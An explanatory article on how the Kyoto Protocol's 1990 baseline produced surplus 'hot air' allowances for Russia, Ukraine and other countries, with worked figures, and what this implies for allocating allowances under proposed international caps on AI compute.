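# The Kyoto Protocol's 1990 baseline and its surplus allowances: lessons for capping AI compute

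## What is a baseline, and how did the Kyoto Protocol use one?

The Kyoto Protocol is an international treaty that limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Negotiators adopted it in Kyoto, Japan, on 11 December 1997 as an addition to the 1992 United Nations climate convention, and it entered into force on 16 February 2005. Its first binding limits covered 2008 to 2012. Each industrialised country received a fixed number of allowances, or permits to emit, based on its emissions in a baseline year, usually 1990. A baseline, also called a base year or reference date, is the past date whose measured level determines how many allowances each holder receives.

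The choice of 1990 as the baseline gave Russia and Ukraine billions of tonnes more in allowances than they needed. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, industry in both countries shrank, and by 1997 they emitted far less than they had in 1990. The protocol still based their allowances on 1990 emissions, and critics called the excess "hot air".

Limits on AI compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run AI systems, could require a similar choice. Some researchers want governments to set such limits. If governments divided the permitted compute according to the chips each state or firm held on a certain date, someone would have to choose that date.

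### How cap-and-trade works

Kyoto was a cap-and-trade scheme among states. Such a scheme sets a cap, or limit, on the total amount of some activity. The authority in charge issues allowances that add up to the cap, and every emitter must hold one allowance for each tonne it emits. Emitters may buy and sell allowances among themselves.

Suppose two factories emit 60 tonnes each, and a regulator caps their total at 100 by giving each factory 50 one-tonne allowances. The older factory can cut emissions for $10 a tonne and the newer one for $50. Without trade, each cuts 10 tonnes, at a joint cost of $600. With trade, the older factory cuts 20 tonnes for $200 and sells its 10 spare allowances to the newer one for between $10 and $50 each. Emissions total 100 tonnes either way, but the cuts cost a third as much with trade.

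An allowance has a price only because the cap makes it scarce, and economists call that value the scarcity rent. If allowances trade at $30, the hundred allowances are worth $3,000, which is fifteen times what the factories spent on cutting. Most disputes over cap-and-trade are about who gets that money, which depends on how the allowances are handed out. Under an auction, emitters pay for allowances and the government collects the rent. Equal shares give every person, or every state, the same number of allowances. Grandfathering gives allowances away free in proportion to past emissions, and it is the only one of these methods that needs a baseline.

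In the textbook model, the rule for handing out allowances doesn't affect where the cuts happen. The older factory makes the cuts under all of these rules, because every tonne it emits uses up an allowance it could have sold or avoided buying. But the model assumes that trading is cheap and that nobody changes their behaviour to get a bigger allocation.

A windfall is a gain from an allocation that the holder did nothing to earn. Under grandfathering, both factories get one, because each receives allowances worth $1,500 for having polluted in the past. But neither has more allowances than it needs.

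### The formula and its exceptions

Kyoto grandfathered allowances and then scaled them by a negotiated percentage. In the United Nations (1997) text of the treaty, Article 3.7 contains the rule for 2008 to 2012:

$$\text{assigned amount} = \text{base-year emissions} \times \text{Annex B percentage} \times 5$$

The assigned amount is a country's total allowance for the period. Annex B, at the back of the treaty, lists the percentages, and the calculation multiplies by five because the period lasted five years. One assigned amount unit (AAU) covers one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the amount of another greenhouse gas with the same warming effect.

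Switzerland, for example, had base-year emissions of 52.8 million tonnes and a percentage of 92, which gives 48.6 million tonnes a year and 243 million AAUs for the five-year period. It could divide its emissions among the five years however it liked, since the limit applied to the total. The base years, percentages and base-year emissions in the table below come from the official list published by the UNFCCC, the secretariat of the climate convention. The last column is calculated with the formula.

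| Country | Base year (main gases) | Percentage | Base-year emissions (million tonnes) | Assigned amount, 2008–2012 (million AAUs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1990 | 92 | 52.8 | 243 |
| Japan | 1990 | 94 | 1,261.3 | 5,928 |
| Hungary | 1985–87 | 94 | 115.4 | 542 |
| Poland | 1988 | 94 | 563.4 | 2,648 |
| Ukraine | 1990 | 100 | 920.8 | 4,604 |
| Russia | 1990 | 100 | 3,323.4 | 16,617 |

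Countries negotiated their percentages. Article 3.1 sets a collective aim of cutting industrialised countries' emissions to at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels, but no formula links that aim to any one country's figure. Australia obtained 108 per cent and Iceland 110. The European Community had 92 per cent as a bloc. Article 4 let its members divide the burden among themselves, and they agreed on figures as different as 72 per cent for Luxembourg and 127 for Portugal.

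Because the baseline was multiplied by five, each extra tonne of base-year emissions brought Poland 4.7 extra AAUs and Russia five. Countries therefore benefited from exceptions to the 1990 rule that raised their baselines.

Article 3.5 made an exception to the 1990 baseline for the economies in transition, Kyoto's term for former Soviet-bloc countries moving to a market economy. Those that had already settled on another base year at a conference of the convention's members kept it. Others could ask the treaty's members to approve a different historical year. Bulgaria and Poland used 1988, Hungary 1985 to 1987, Romania 1989 and Slovenia 1986, while Russia and Ukraine stayed with 1990. A country whose emissions had peaked before 1990 gained allowances by using an earlier base year.

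Article 3.8 let any industrialised country use 1995 instead of 1990 as the baseline year for three kinds of fluorine-based industrial gas (hydrofluorocarbons, perfluorocarbons and sulphur hexafluoride). Russia and Japan did so, while Ukraine kept 1990. Article 3.7 let countries count emissions from changes in land use, such as the clearing of forest, in their baseline if those changes had been a net source of emissions in 1990. A larger baseline meant more allowances.

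The treaty has no way to recalculate a country's assigned amount if its circumstances change after the base year. Countries could trade allowances, and credits for forests and emission-cutting projects could add to a country's total, but a collapse in output left its assigned amount unchanged. Under Article 5.2, even an improved method for estimating emissions applied only to commitment periods that the members adopted after the revision. Rebasing, meaning a new calculation from a different baseline, had to wait for the next period, and Article 3.9 required an amendment to Annex B for that.

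Unused allowances kept their value because countries could sell them or save them. Article 17 allowed countries with Annex B targets to trade allowances as a supplement to cuts at home. Articles 3.10 and 3.11 added the quantity traded to the buyer's assigned amount and subtracted it from the seller's. Under Article 3.13, a country that emitted less than its assigned amount could ask to add the difference to its allowance for later periods, which is called carry-over or banking. The article set no limit on the quantity and no expiry date.

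### Surplus as a formula

Surplus means the allowances a holder has beyond what it would have needed without any effort to cut. Write $A$ for the assigned amount and $E_0$ for the emissions the country would have produced over the five years if it had made no such effort:

$$S = A - E_0$$

A country with base-year emissions of 100 million tonnes and a target of 92 per cent has an $A$ of 460 million tonnes over the five-year commitment period. If its heavy industry closes and its no-effort emissions settle at 80 million tonnes a year, $E_0$ is 400 million and the surplus $S$ is 60 million. If its economy grows instead and no-effort emissions reach 110 million a year, $S$ is minus 90 million, and the country has to cover the shortfall by cutting emissions or buying allowances.

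A country has a surplus whenever its no-effort emissions, as a share of its baseline, are below its Annex B percentage. If its target is 92 per cent, those emissions must be more than 8 per cent below the baseline. Russia and Ukraine had targets of 100 per cent, so any no-effort drop below the baseline gave them a surplus.

The trouble with this definition is that nobody can observe $E_0$. Emission inventories record actual emissions, $E$, and what a country has left over at the end of the period mixes two things:

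$$A - E = (A - E_0) + (E_0 - E)$$

If the shrunken country in the example also insulates its housing and cuts emissions to 76 million tonnes a year, it ends the period with 80 million unused allowances. Of these, 60 million are surplus and 20 million come from the insulation. Articles 3.13 and 17 apply equally to all 80 million. Any published figure for surplus therefore depends on an estimate of what emissions would have been without deliberate cuts, and estimates differ.

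When the country sells the 20 million allowances that its insulation freed up, total emissions don't change, because the buyer emits 20 million tonnes more and the seller has emitted 20 million less. Selling the other 60 million raises total emissions, because the seller was never going to emit those tonnes. The total still stays within the cap, which was looser than it seemed because it included them.

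### Compute and the ways to cap it

AI developers train and run their models on specialised chips, whose computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, converts other chips by their peak number of 8-bit operations per second, so a chip with three times the H100's rate counts as three H100e. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a facility drawing 10 megawatts of power has a capacity of roughly 10,000 H100e.

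An H100e measures capacity, the rate at which a chip can work. Researchers measure the size of a training run, the long computation that produces a model, by its total FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps). Capacity relates to total FLOP roughly as the size of a power station relates to the electricity it generates over a year.

A compute cap limits the computing capacity that anyone may build, hold or use. It can limit the size of a training run, the stock of chips that a state or firm holds, or the number of new chips made each year. *The Closing Window* (2026), for instance, sets out a regime in which states prohibit training runs above a certain number of FLOP and monitor chips to check compliance.

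Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that six would track chip production but only two would cap it. Several proposals also set thresholds for the size of a cluster, which is a group of chips that can work together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, counts any set of chips with more than 16 H100e of computing capacity or memory as a "covered chip cluster".

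### Where compute caps stand

All of these were still proposals in late November 2026, and the main governments were not publicly negotiating over any of them. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries had agreed in September to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November. (The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for advanced AI in general.) US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November, in remarks reported by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and said they had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, but he did not mention a limit on compute.

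President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, Bessent told CNBC afterwards (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). But in a speech to the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said that the United States opposed any global regulation of AI, or anything else that might control or restrain it, and would not let it happen, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. An international compute cap would be such a restraint, so one that includes the United States looks very unlikely while he holds this position.

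The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* listed those controls among the disputes that the Shenzhen meeting left open. Export controls limit what one rival can buy, but they don't set a global total or create allowances to divide among countries.

### Which compute caps need a baseline

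A limit on training runs needs no baseline, because it sets the same maximum number of FLOP for everyone and gives no one a share. The same is true of a rule about cluster size.

If governments cap the total stock of chips or yearly production, they must decide how to divide the allowed amount. They could auction it or split it equally without a baseline. To divide it by past holdings or purchases, they would need a reference date or period and a trusted count of who had what. This follows from how allocation works in general; the proposals above do not state it. Carbon markets are an obvious source of methods, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) already borrows the idea of a carbon market, as an incentive for efficiency that would make AI more accessible and sustainable.

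The surplus formula carries over if $A$ is the compute a holder may have and $E_0$ is the compute it would have had without the cap. But a Kyoto allowance covered one tonne of emissions, once, whereas permission to hold a chip lasts as long as the rules allow, so a generous allocation of chip allowances could keep benefiting its holder year after year. A cap on yearly production is closer to Kyoto, because each allowance would cover one new chip and then be used up.

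## Why did the 1990 baseline give Russia and Ukraine more allowances than they needed?

In 1990 Russia and Ukraine were still running Soviet heavy industry, and their emissions were close to their peak. Ten years later Russia emitted about 40 per cent less and Ukraine 56 per cent less. Neither country's emissions had recovered much by 2008, when Kyoto's first commitment period began. Both countries nevertheless held allowances equal to their 1990 emissions for each of the period's five years.

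### How far emissions fell

Carbon dioxide emissions in the region peaked in the late 1980s and dropped sharply in the early 1990s, as Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor (2001) showed in *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations*. They fell because central planning broke down and many old industrial plants closed, according to *The Phantom Menace* (2012), a briefing by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch.

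Russia's greenhouse gas emissions fell by 40 per cent from 1990 to their lowest point in 1998, from 3,352 million to 1,996 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to tables it filed with the UNFCCC (Russian Federation, *BR CTF submission workbook*, 2014). They fell by 5 per cent in 1991 and by another 15 per cent in 1992. These totals exclude forests and other land use.

Most sectors of the economy shrank at the same time. Between 1990 and 1998, carbon dioxide emissions from fuel burnt in manufacturing and construction fell by 59 per cent and those from transport by 44 per cent, while agricultural emissions halved. Emissions from power stations and other energy industries fell by only 27 per cent.

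The largest single drop was in a fuel-burning category labelled only "Other", which fell from 263 million tonnes in 1991 to 33 million in 1992, nearly half of that year's decline. The remaining fuel-burning categories also fell in 1992, so the fuel was not simply reclassified under one of them. But this drop is the hardest to interpret, because 1992 was the first year after the Soviet Union dissolved and some of the drop may come from a change in what Russian statistics covered.

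Ukraine's emissions fell by a larger proportion than Russia's, from 940 million tonnes in 1990 to 412 million in 2000, and were still at 401 million in 2012, according to the UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2012* (2014). Across all the economies in transition, emissions fell by 38 per cent between 1990 and 2012, while those of the other industrialised countries rose by 2 per cent.

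When negotiators met in Kyoto in 1997, Russia emitted about 2,030 million tonnes a year, and its target allowed an average of 3,323 million. The commitment period was still eleven years away, so an economic recovery could have closed the gap. But Russia's emissions would have had to grow by more than 4 per cent a year from 1998 to return to the 1990 level by 2010, and they grew by a little under 1 per cent a year.

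### A forecast from 2001

Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor estimated the surplus before anyone knew how the recovery would go. They used six energy scenarios that the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre in Austria, had built with the World Energy Council. Each scenario combines assumptions about economic growth, fuel supplies and technology. Two linked models, one of the economy and one of the energy system, calculate emissions from those assumptions.

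The scenarios give emissions every ten years for the former Soviet Union as a whole, so Victor and colleagues interpolated to estimate emissions for 2008 to 2012. They assigned 63 per cent of the regional total to Russia and 17 per cent to Ukraine, the two countries' shares in 1990, and then subtracted each country's total from five times its 1990 emissions. They counted only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels.

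The original results are in tonnes of carbon. The last column of the table gives them in tonnes of carbon dioxide, multiplied by 3.67, the ratio of the molecular weight of carbon dioxide (44) to the weight of the carbon in it (12).

| Scenario | Main assumptions | Russia (million tonnes of carbon) | Ukraine | Both | Both, in billion tonnes of CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | High growth, plentiful oil and gas | 102 | 28 | 130 | 0.48 |
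| A2 | High growth, mostly coal | 9 | 3 | 12 | 0.04 |
| A3 | High growth, shift to renewables and nuclear | 367 | 101 | 468 | 1.72 |
| B | Moderate growth, "middle course" | 877 | 241 | 1,117 | 4.10 |
| C1 | Strong environmental policy, nuclear phased out | 532 | 146 | 677 | 2.48 |
| C2 | Strong environmental policy, new reactors | 552 | 152 | 703 | 2.58 |

Every scenario produces a surplus, although in A2 it is close to zero. The middle scenario, B, produces a larger surplus than the two green scenarios because it assumes the weakest recovery in the former Soviet economies, and a weak economy burns less fuel whatever its climate policy.

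The green scenarios, C1 and C2, also include a carbon tax that starts after 2000, so some of their unused allowances would come from deliberate cuts. Allowances freed by those cuts don't count as surplus under the definition used here ($A - E_0$). The A and B scenarios have no such tax, so they fit the definition, and they include both ends of the range.

The value of the surplus depended on the price of an allowance, which nobody knew. Victor and colleagues tried $20, $50 and $150 per tonne of carbon, or roughly $5, $14 and $41 per tonne of carbon dioxide. In scenario B, the surplus was worth between $22 billion and $170 billion over the five years, in 1990 dollars. That is $4 billion to $34 billion a year, compared with the $10 billion Russia earned from natural gas exports in 1997. In scenario A2, the surplus would fetch less than $2 billion even at the highest price.

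A large surplus didn't necessarily mean a large income for Russia and Ukraine. In the green scenarios, the rich countries meet their own targets and don't need to buy allowances, so the price would be low or zero. In scenario B, they fall about 2,700 million tonnes of carbon short, more than twice what Russia and Ukraine have to sell. Victor and colleagues also warned that cheap credits from projects in developing countries could keep the price to a few dollars and the two countries' five-year income to $10 billion or less.

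### How the forecast compares with what happened

The middle projection was the closest, but it still underestimated the fall in emissions. It implied that emissions in both countries would average 27 per cent below 1990 levels. Russia's emissions actually averaged 33 per cent below its baseline in 2008–2012, and Ukraine's averaged 57 per cent below.

Russia emitted 2,264 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from burning fuel in 1990 and an average of about 1,420 million tonnes a year from 2008 to 2011. If 2012 was similar, its emissions from 2008 to 2012 were 4.2 billion tonnes lower than five years at the 1990 level. The central forecast for the same kind of emissions was a gap of 3.2 billion. Ukraine emitted 719 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from all sources in 1990 and an average of 299 million a year from 2010 to 2012. At that rate, its five-year gap was about 2.1 billion tonnes, more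 than twice the forecast of 0.9 billion.

The error for Ukraine came largely from the method. Dividing the region's emissions according to 1990 shares assumes that emissions fall at the same rate throughout the region, but Ukraine's fell much faster than Russia's.

Victor and colleagues had less information than later researchers, and other forecasts at the time were of similar size. The US Energy Information Administration expected the former Soviet Union's emissions in 2010 to be 324 million tonnes of carbon below the Kyoto limit. A model by MacCracken and colleagues gave 247 million, compared with an average of 275 million a year in scenario B. The Energy Information Administration had raised its earlier figure because the recession had lasted longer than it expected and the recovery used more natural gas and less coal.

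Leaving out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide was a known weakness. Reilly and colleagues had argued in 1999 that including them could shrink the former Soviet surplus by nearly 60 per cent. Victor and colleagues doubted this, because the result relied on cost data from the United States and seemed to overstate future methane emissions. Later inventories support their doubts, because counting the other gases made the surplus larger. Russia's emissions of these gases fell by about a quarter between 1990 and 2011, and Ukraine's fell by more than half between 1990 and 2012.

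Forests were a harder problem because studies of how much carbon Russian forests absorbed or released differed by about 200 million tonnes a year. Over five years, that difference adds up to 1,000 million tonnes, nearly as much as the largest estimate of the surplus.

### How large the surplus turned out to be

Russia and Ukraine together had about 8.1 billion more allowances than they needed to cover their emissions in 2008–2012. Russia emitted 11.2 billion tonnes, based on the workbook's totals for 2008 and 2009 and the UNFCCC's for 2010–2012. Its assigned amount was 16.6 billion, which left a surplus of 5.5 billion. Ukraine emitted about 2.0 billion tonnes and had 4.6 billion allowances, which left 2.6 billion. Its emissions totals for 2008 and 2009 come from Carbon Market Watch's rounded figures.

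The timing of the fall in emissions suggests that few of these unused allowances, $A - E$, came from deliberate cuts. Russia's emissions reached their lowest point in 1998, seven years before the treaty entered into force, and were higher in every year of the commitment period. In Ukraine, nearly all of the fall had happened by 2000. So 8.1 billion is probably a good estimate of the surplus, though slightly too high.

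It is also about twice the 4.1 billion that Victor and colleagues expected in their central scenario. Just over half of the difference is because the two countries burnt less fuel than the scenario assumed. Most of the rest comes from the gases and industrial processes that the forecast left out.

Estimates for all countries together are higher and vary widely. Climate Action Network's *Time to Get Rid of All That Hot Air* (2010), an article in the campaigners' newsletter at that year's climate talks, made its own calculation. *Unveiling Assigned Amount Unit (AAU) Trades* (Aldrich and Koerner, 2012) collected the range from earlier research. Carbon Market Watch's 2012 briefing used a 2010 projection, and its *Empty targets* (2019) counted the allowances still in national accounts.

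| Estimate | Countries | What it measures | Billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor and colleagues, 2001 | Russia and Ukraine | Forecast, central scenario, fossil-fuel CO2 only | 4.1 |
| Inventories, as calculated above | Russia and Ukraine | Allowances minus emissions, all gases | 8.1 |
| Climate Action Network, 2010 | All | Projected surplus | 7–11 |
| Aldrich and Koerner, 2012 | All | Range in earlier research | 8–13 |
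| Carbon Market Watch, 2012 | All | Projected surplus | 13.2 |
| Carbon Market Watch, 2019 | All | Allowances still in accounts | 14.1 |

Estimates of the surplus vary partly because they cover different gases and countries. The lowest counts only carbon dioxide from Russia and Ukraine, while Central Europe alone added about 3 billion tonnes in the 2012 projection. The date of the estimate also matters, because the financial crisis cut emissions partway through the period. Russia's emissions fell by 5 per cent between 2008 and 2009. Because of the crisis, Carbon Market Watch expected the final surplus to be near the top of the published ranges.

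The third is that the figures measure different things. The 14.1 billion is what remained of 57.6 billion allowances after countries had used 42.7 billion to cover their emissions, so it includes allowances left over because a country cut emissions on purpose. The United Kingdom, for instance, had 243 million left.

Two of the national figures behind these totals look wrong as measures of surplus. One is the 2012 projection of 7.3 billion surplus allowances for Russia. That would require Russia to have emitted an average of 1.86 billion tonnes a year in 2008–2012, less than it emitted in any year from 1990 to 2012. Either the projection included something besides ordinary emissions, such as forest credits, or it was too high by nearly 2 billion.

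The 2019 count lists 4.0 billion allowances for Ukraine, although its allowances exceeded its emissions by only 2.6 billion and its sales in this period should have made the number smaller still. Ukraine had probably not yet surrendered allowances for all of its emissions when the count took place. If so, about 1.4 billion of the 14.1 billion was never surplus. The count for Russia, 5.1 billion, is close to the 5.5 billion from the inventories, and allowances that Russia converted into project credits could explain the difference.

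Russia's surplus also grew because Russia raised its estimate of its 1990 emissions. Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the estimate had long stood at 2.99 billion tonnes before a series of revisions added 333 million. Over the five-year commitment period, the revisions gave Russia about 1.7 billion more allowances, nearly a third of its surplus.

The last of these revisions happened during the official check of Russia's accounts. Russia first reported base-year emissions of 3,216 million tonnes, according to the UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the initial report of the Russian Federation* (2008). After outside experts visited Moscow in July 2007 and questioned the estimates, Russia raised its figure to 3,323 million tonnes. This increased its assigned amount from 16.08 billion to 16.62 billion allowances, a gain of 535 million.

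Better methods often raise the estimates for later years too, and then the surplus hardly changes. But Russia's estimate for 1990 rose by 107 million tonnes while its estimate for 2004 fell by 26 million. The review contains no evidence that Russia inflated the 1990 figure, and the experts had asked for many of the corrections. But they also found considerable gaps in the inventory, and Russia had analysed the uncertainty only for agriculture and land use. Russia's allowance for five years therefore depended on an uncertain estimate of its emissions seventeen years in the past, when it was still part of the Soviet Union.

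### The countries that chose an earlier year

Some Eastern European countries got more generous baselines than Russia and Ukraine. Emissions in much of the region had begun to fall before 1990, and Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania used an exception in the treaty to take base years from the second half of the 1980s.

Emissions in those years were 15 to 17 per cent higher than in 1990, according to Victor and colleagues. To see what this does to a target, multiply the negotiated percentage by the ratio between the two years:

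$$\text{target relative to 1990} = \text{Annex B percentage} \times \frac{\text{base-year emissions}}{\text{1990 emissions}}$$

Hungary and Poland had targets of 94 per cent of base-year emissions. If those emissions were 16 per cent above the 1990 level, this nominal 6 per cent cut allowed them to emit 9 per cent more than in 1990 ($0.94 \times 1.16 = 1.09$). For Bulgaria and Romania, with targets of 92 per cent, the same calculation gives an increase of about 7 per cent.

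Victor and colleagues calculated a combined target for Eastern Europe, weighting each country by its emissions. If every country had used 1990 as its baseline, the target would have been a 7 per cent cut. Because some used earlier years, it was a 3.3 per cent increase over 1990 levels. The earlier baselines also help explain why the industrialised countries' combined target for carbon dioxide was a cut of 4.7 per cent rather than the 5 per cent that the treaty announced.

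By their figures, Eastern Europe emitted 284 million tonnes of carbon from fossil fuels in 1990. The earlier base years added 10.3 per cent of that to the region's allowances, which is 29 million tonnes a year, or 146 million tonnes over five years (about 540 million tonnes of carbon dioxide). The region's whole surplus in scenario B was 345 million tonnes of carbon, so roughly two fifths of it came from the earlier base years and the rest from the decline in emissions after 1990.

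The choice of base year matters more under faster growth. Scenario A1 gives Eastern Europe a surplus of 60 million tonnes of carbon, less than the 146 million it gained by using base years before 1990. With a 1990 baseline, these countries would have been about 86 million tonnes short and would have had to cut emissions or buy allowances.

Aldrich and Koerner consider whether a future agreement should set a suitable base year for each country, to account for economic trends, civil wars and natural disasters. They expect this would only start an argument about every country's year. The Eastern European exceptions lend that worry some support, since the chosen year gave all four countries more allowances than 1990 would have.

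### What a later baseline would have changed

Suppose the negotiators had kept every percentage target the same but used a later base year for Russia and Ukraine. Both countries had a target of 100 per cent, so each one's assigned amount for 2008–2012 would have been five times its emissions in the new base year. The table compares this amount with what each country emitted over those five years. The Russian figures for the later base years come from the 2014 workbook, and Ukraine's figure for 2000 comes from the UNFCCC's 2014 data.

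| Country and base year | Assigned amount (million) | Left over after 2008–2012 emissions (million) | Share of the original leftover removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1990 (actual) | 16,617 | 5,458 | – |
| Russia, 1992 | 13,427 | 2,268 | 58% |
| Russia, 1995 | 10,995 | −164 | all |
| Russia, 2000 | 10,235 | −924 | all |
| Ukraine, 1990 (actual) | 4,604 | 2,609 | – |
| Ukraine, 1995 (estimate) | 2,370–3,382 | 375–1,387 | 47–86% |
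| Ukraine, 2000 | 2,062 | 67 | 97% |

A 1995 baseline would have matched Russia's needs almost exactly, leaving it short by 164 million tonnes, or 1.5 per cent of its emissions over the five years. Ordinary revisions to an inventory can be that large; for example, two sets of Russian figures from 2014 differ by 1.6 per cent for 2011. With a 2000 baseline, Russia would have been 924 million tonnes short and would have had to cut its emissions by about 8 per cent or buy allowances. Using the slightly lower emissions for 2000 in the 2008 review would raise that shortfall to about 1,120 million tonnes.

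Russian emissions fell so quickly after the Soviet Union broke up that setting the baseline at 1992 instead of 1990 would have removed more than half of the surplus.

Ukraine's 1995 figures are estimates, because the UNFCCC's table skips from 1990 to 2000. If emissions fell by the same amount each year, Ukraine emitted 676 million tonnes in 1995, and a 1995 baseline would have removed about half of its surplus. But 88 per cent of Russia's fall in emissions between 1990 and 2000 had happened by 1995. If Ukraine's emissions followed the same pattern, they were about 474 million tonnes in 1995, and the baseline would have removed 86 per cent of the surplus. The second estimate is probably closer, since the economic collapse hit both countries in the early 1990s. A 2000 baseline would have removed almost all of Ukraine's surplus.

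A 1995 baseline would have removed between 83 and 95 per cent of Russia and Ukraine's combined 8.1 billion unused allowances, if Russia's small shortfall is set aside. A 2000 baseline would have removed 99 per cent.

The negotiators could have used 1995. That year was already over when they met in 1997, and they allowed it as a baseline for the fluorine-based gases. Choosing a future year such as 2000 would have given each country a reason to emit more until that year ended.

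The calculation's main limitation is that it holds everything else fixed. Countries bargained over their percentages knowing what the baseline was, so with a 1995 baseline Russia would probably have asked for more than 100 per cent, or refused to sign. Victor and colleagues thought that Russia and Ukraine would leave the treaty once their surplus ran out. They estimated that the surplus could run out as early as 2011 in their fast-growing coal scenario. In their middle scenario, it would last until 2040 if the limit stayed at the 1990 level indefinitely.

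Moving every country to a later baseline would also have loosened limits outside the former Soviet bloc, where emissions were rising. The United States emitted 14 per cent more in 2000 than in 1990, Canada 22 per cent more and Spain 34 per cent more. If each country's allowance had moved in proportion to its emissions, switching from 1990 to 2000 would have cut the allowances of the economies in transition by about 2.5 billion tonnes a year and raised those of the other industrialised countries by 1.2 billion, offsetting nearly half of the cut.

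## What did reunified Germany gain from the 1990 baseline?

Germany's 1990 baseline covered both East and West, which reunified that October, so it also included Soviet-era industry that was about to collapse. By the best available estimate, reunification alone cut German emissions by roughly 9 per cent of their 1990 level. But Germany accepted a target of 79 per cent of its 1990 emissions, compared with Russia's 100, so it still had to make cuts of its own and ended up with few spare allowances. Most of the benefit went to other members of the European Union.

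### East Germany's share of the baseline

In 1990 the East produced 9 per cent of reunified Germany's economic output but 30 per cent of its carbon dioxide. It got 69 per cent of its energy from lignite, a soft brown coal that releases a lot of carbon dioxide for the heat it gives. *Greenhouse gas reductions in Germany and the UK* (Eichhammer, Boede and colleagues, 2001), a study for Germany's Federal Environment Agency, traced what happened to the East's emissions.

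In the two years after the Berlin Wall fell in late 1989, eastern Germany's output shrank by about a third and its manufacturing by more than 60 per cent. The East's carbon dioxide emissions fell from 316 million tonnes in 1990 to 180 million in 1995, while the West's rose by 2 million. All of Germany's fall in emissions in those years therefore came from the East.

By 1994 the eastern economy had recovered and its output had passed the 1990 level. But emissions stayed low because the rebuilt economy used energy more efficiently and relied less on heavy industry, and because lignite's share of energy use had dropped to 38 per cent by 1995.

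### Separating reunification from policy

To measure the effect of reunification, Eichhammer and colleagues estimated what Germany would have emitted in 2000 without it. They projected economic output and carbon intensity (carbon dioxide emitted per unit of output) forward from 1990 and multiplied the two. They assumed that until 1995 both halves of the country would have grown at the EU average, the West's carbon intensity would have followed its actual path, and the East's would have kept improving at its 1985–1989 pace. After 1995, they used the actual rates for the whole country.

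Without reunification, Germany would have emitted an estimated 992.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2000. Actual emissions, corrected for warm weather, were 887.6 million tonnes, so reunification had cut them by about 105 million. Reunification made the economy less carbon-intensive, which cut emissions by 115 million tonnes, but it also made the economy grow faster, which added 10 million.

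The estimated cuts from individual policy measures add up to 71 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The largest, 10.6 million, came from a 1991 law that guaranteed a price for renewable electricity. Policy also cut emissions of the other greenhouse gases by 57 million tonnes, nearly all of it through rules on landfill and an agreement with two chemical producers to capture nitrous oxide. Reunification cut them by only 8 million, mainly because eastern farms kept fewer animals.

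Across all the gases, reunification accounts for 47 per cent of the cuts and policy for 53 per cent. For carbon dioxide from energy, reunification's share is 60 per cent. *Greenhouse gas reductions in Germany* (Schleich, Eichhammer and colleagues, 2001), a journal article, reported similar shares, but most of the same researchers wrote it, so it isn't an independent check. The Wuppertal Institute, a German research centre, still relied on the estimate in a summary with emissions data up to 2014.

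The split between reunification and policy depends on debatable choices. The method assumes the effects of reunification ended by 1995, so it counts later plant closures in the East as ordinary progress, which probably makes the estimate for reunification too low. The policy total also includes 7.8 million tonnes from housing renovation in the East, a programme that would hardly have existed without reunification. Counting those tonnes under reunification instead makes the split almost exactly even.

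### Britain's switch from coal to gas

Britain was also lucky with its 1990 baseline. Around 1990 its government privatised electricity and gas and reduced its support for coal, and the EU lifted its limits on burning gas in power stations. Companies then built about 17 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity. Between 1990 and 1999 power stations halved their use of coal, and gas rose from under 1 per cent of their fuel to about a third. Their carbon dioxide emissions fell by 51 million tonnes between 1990 and 2000, slightly more than the fall for the whole country.

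Eichhammer and colleagues credited 62 million tonnes of Britain's cuts to the switch to gas and 11 million to higher output from nuclear plants. This split is less reliable than the German one because they had no similar model for Britain. They used the British government's estimates from its report to the United Nations, but lowered those for renewables and for plants that produce both heat and power. The table gives their figures for all greenhouse gases, corrected for temperature.

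| Million tonnes of CO2-equivalent | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 1990 | 1,237 | 749 |
| Estimate for 2000 with neither special circumstances nor policy | 1,253 | 816 |
| Cut from reunification (Germany) or gas and nuclear (UK) | 113 | 73 |
| Cut from policy | 127 | 84 |
| Emissions in 2000 | 1,013 | 660 |

The special circumstances cut emissions by 9 to 10 per cent of the 1990 level in each country. Without any policy, reunification would have brought Germany down to 92 per cent of its 1990 level, while Britain would have stayed at 99 per cent because the reductions from gas and nuclear power only cancelled out the growth in the rest of the economy.

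### How the EU shared out its target

In June 1998 the EU's fifteen members agreed how to divide their joint target of 92 per cent of base-year emissions, and the *Council Decision of 25 April 2002* made each country's target binding. The targets reflected expected growth, energy mix and industrial structure, among other things. Germany's was 79 per cent, and Eichhammer and colleagues describe the emission cuts from reunification as the main argument for that target.

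The last column of the table shows what each country gained or lost compared with a 92 per cent target, based on the national allowances set out by the European Commission (2010).

| Country | Target, compared with base year | Gain or loss over 2008–2012 (million AAUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | −21% | −801 |
| United Kingdom | −12.5% | −175 |
| Denmark | −21% | −45 |
| Austria | −13% | −20 |
| Luxembourg | −28% | −13 |
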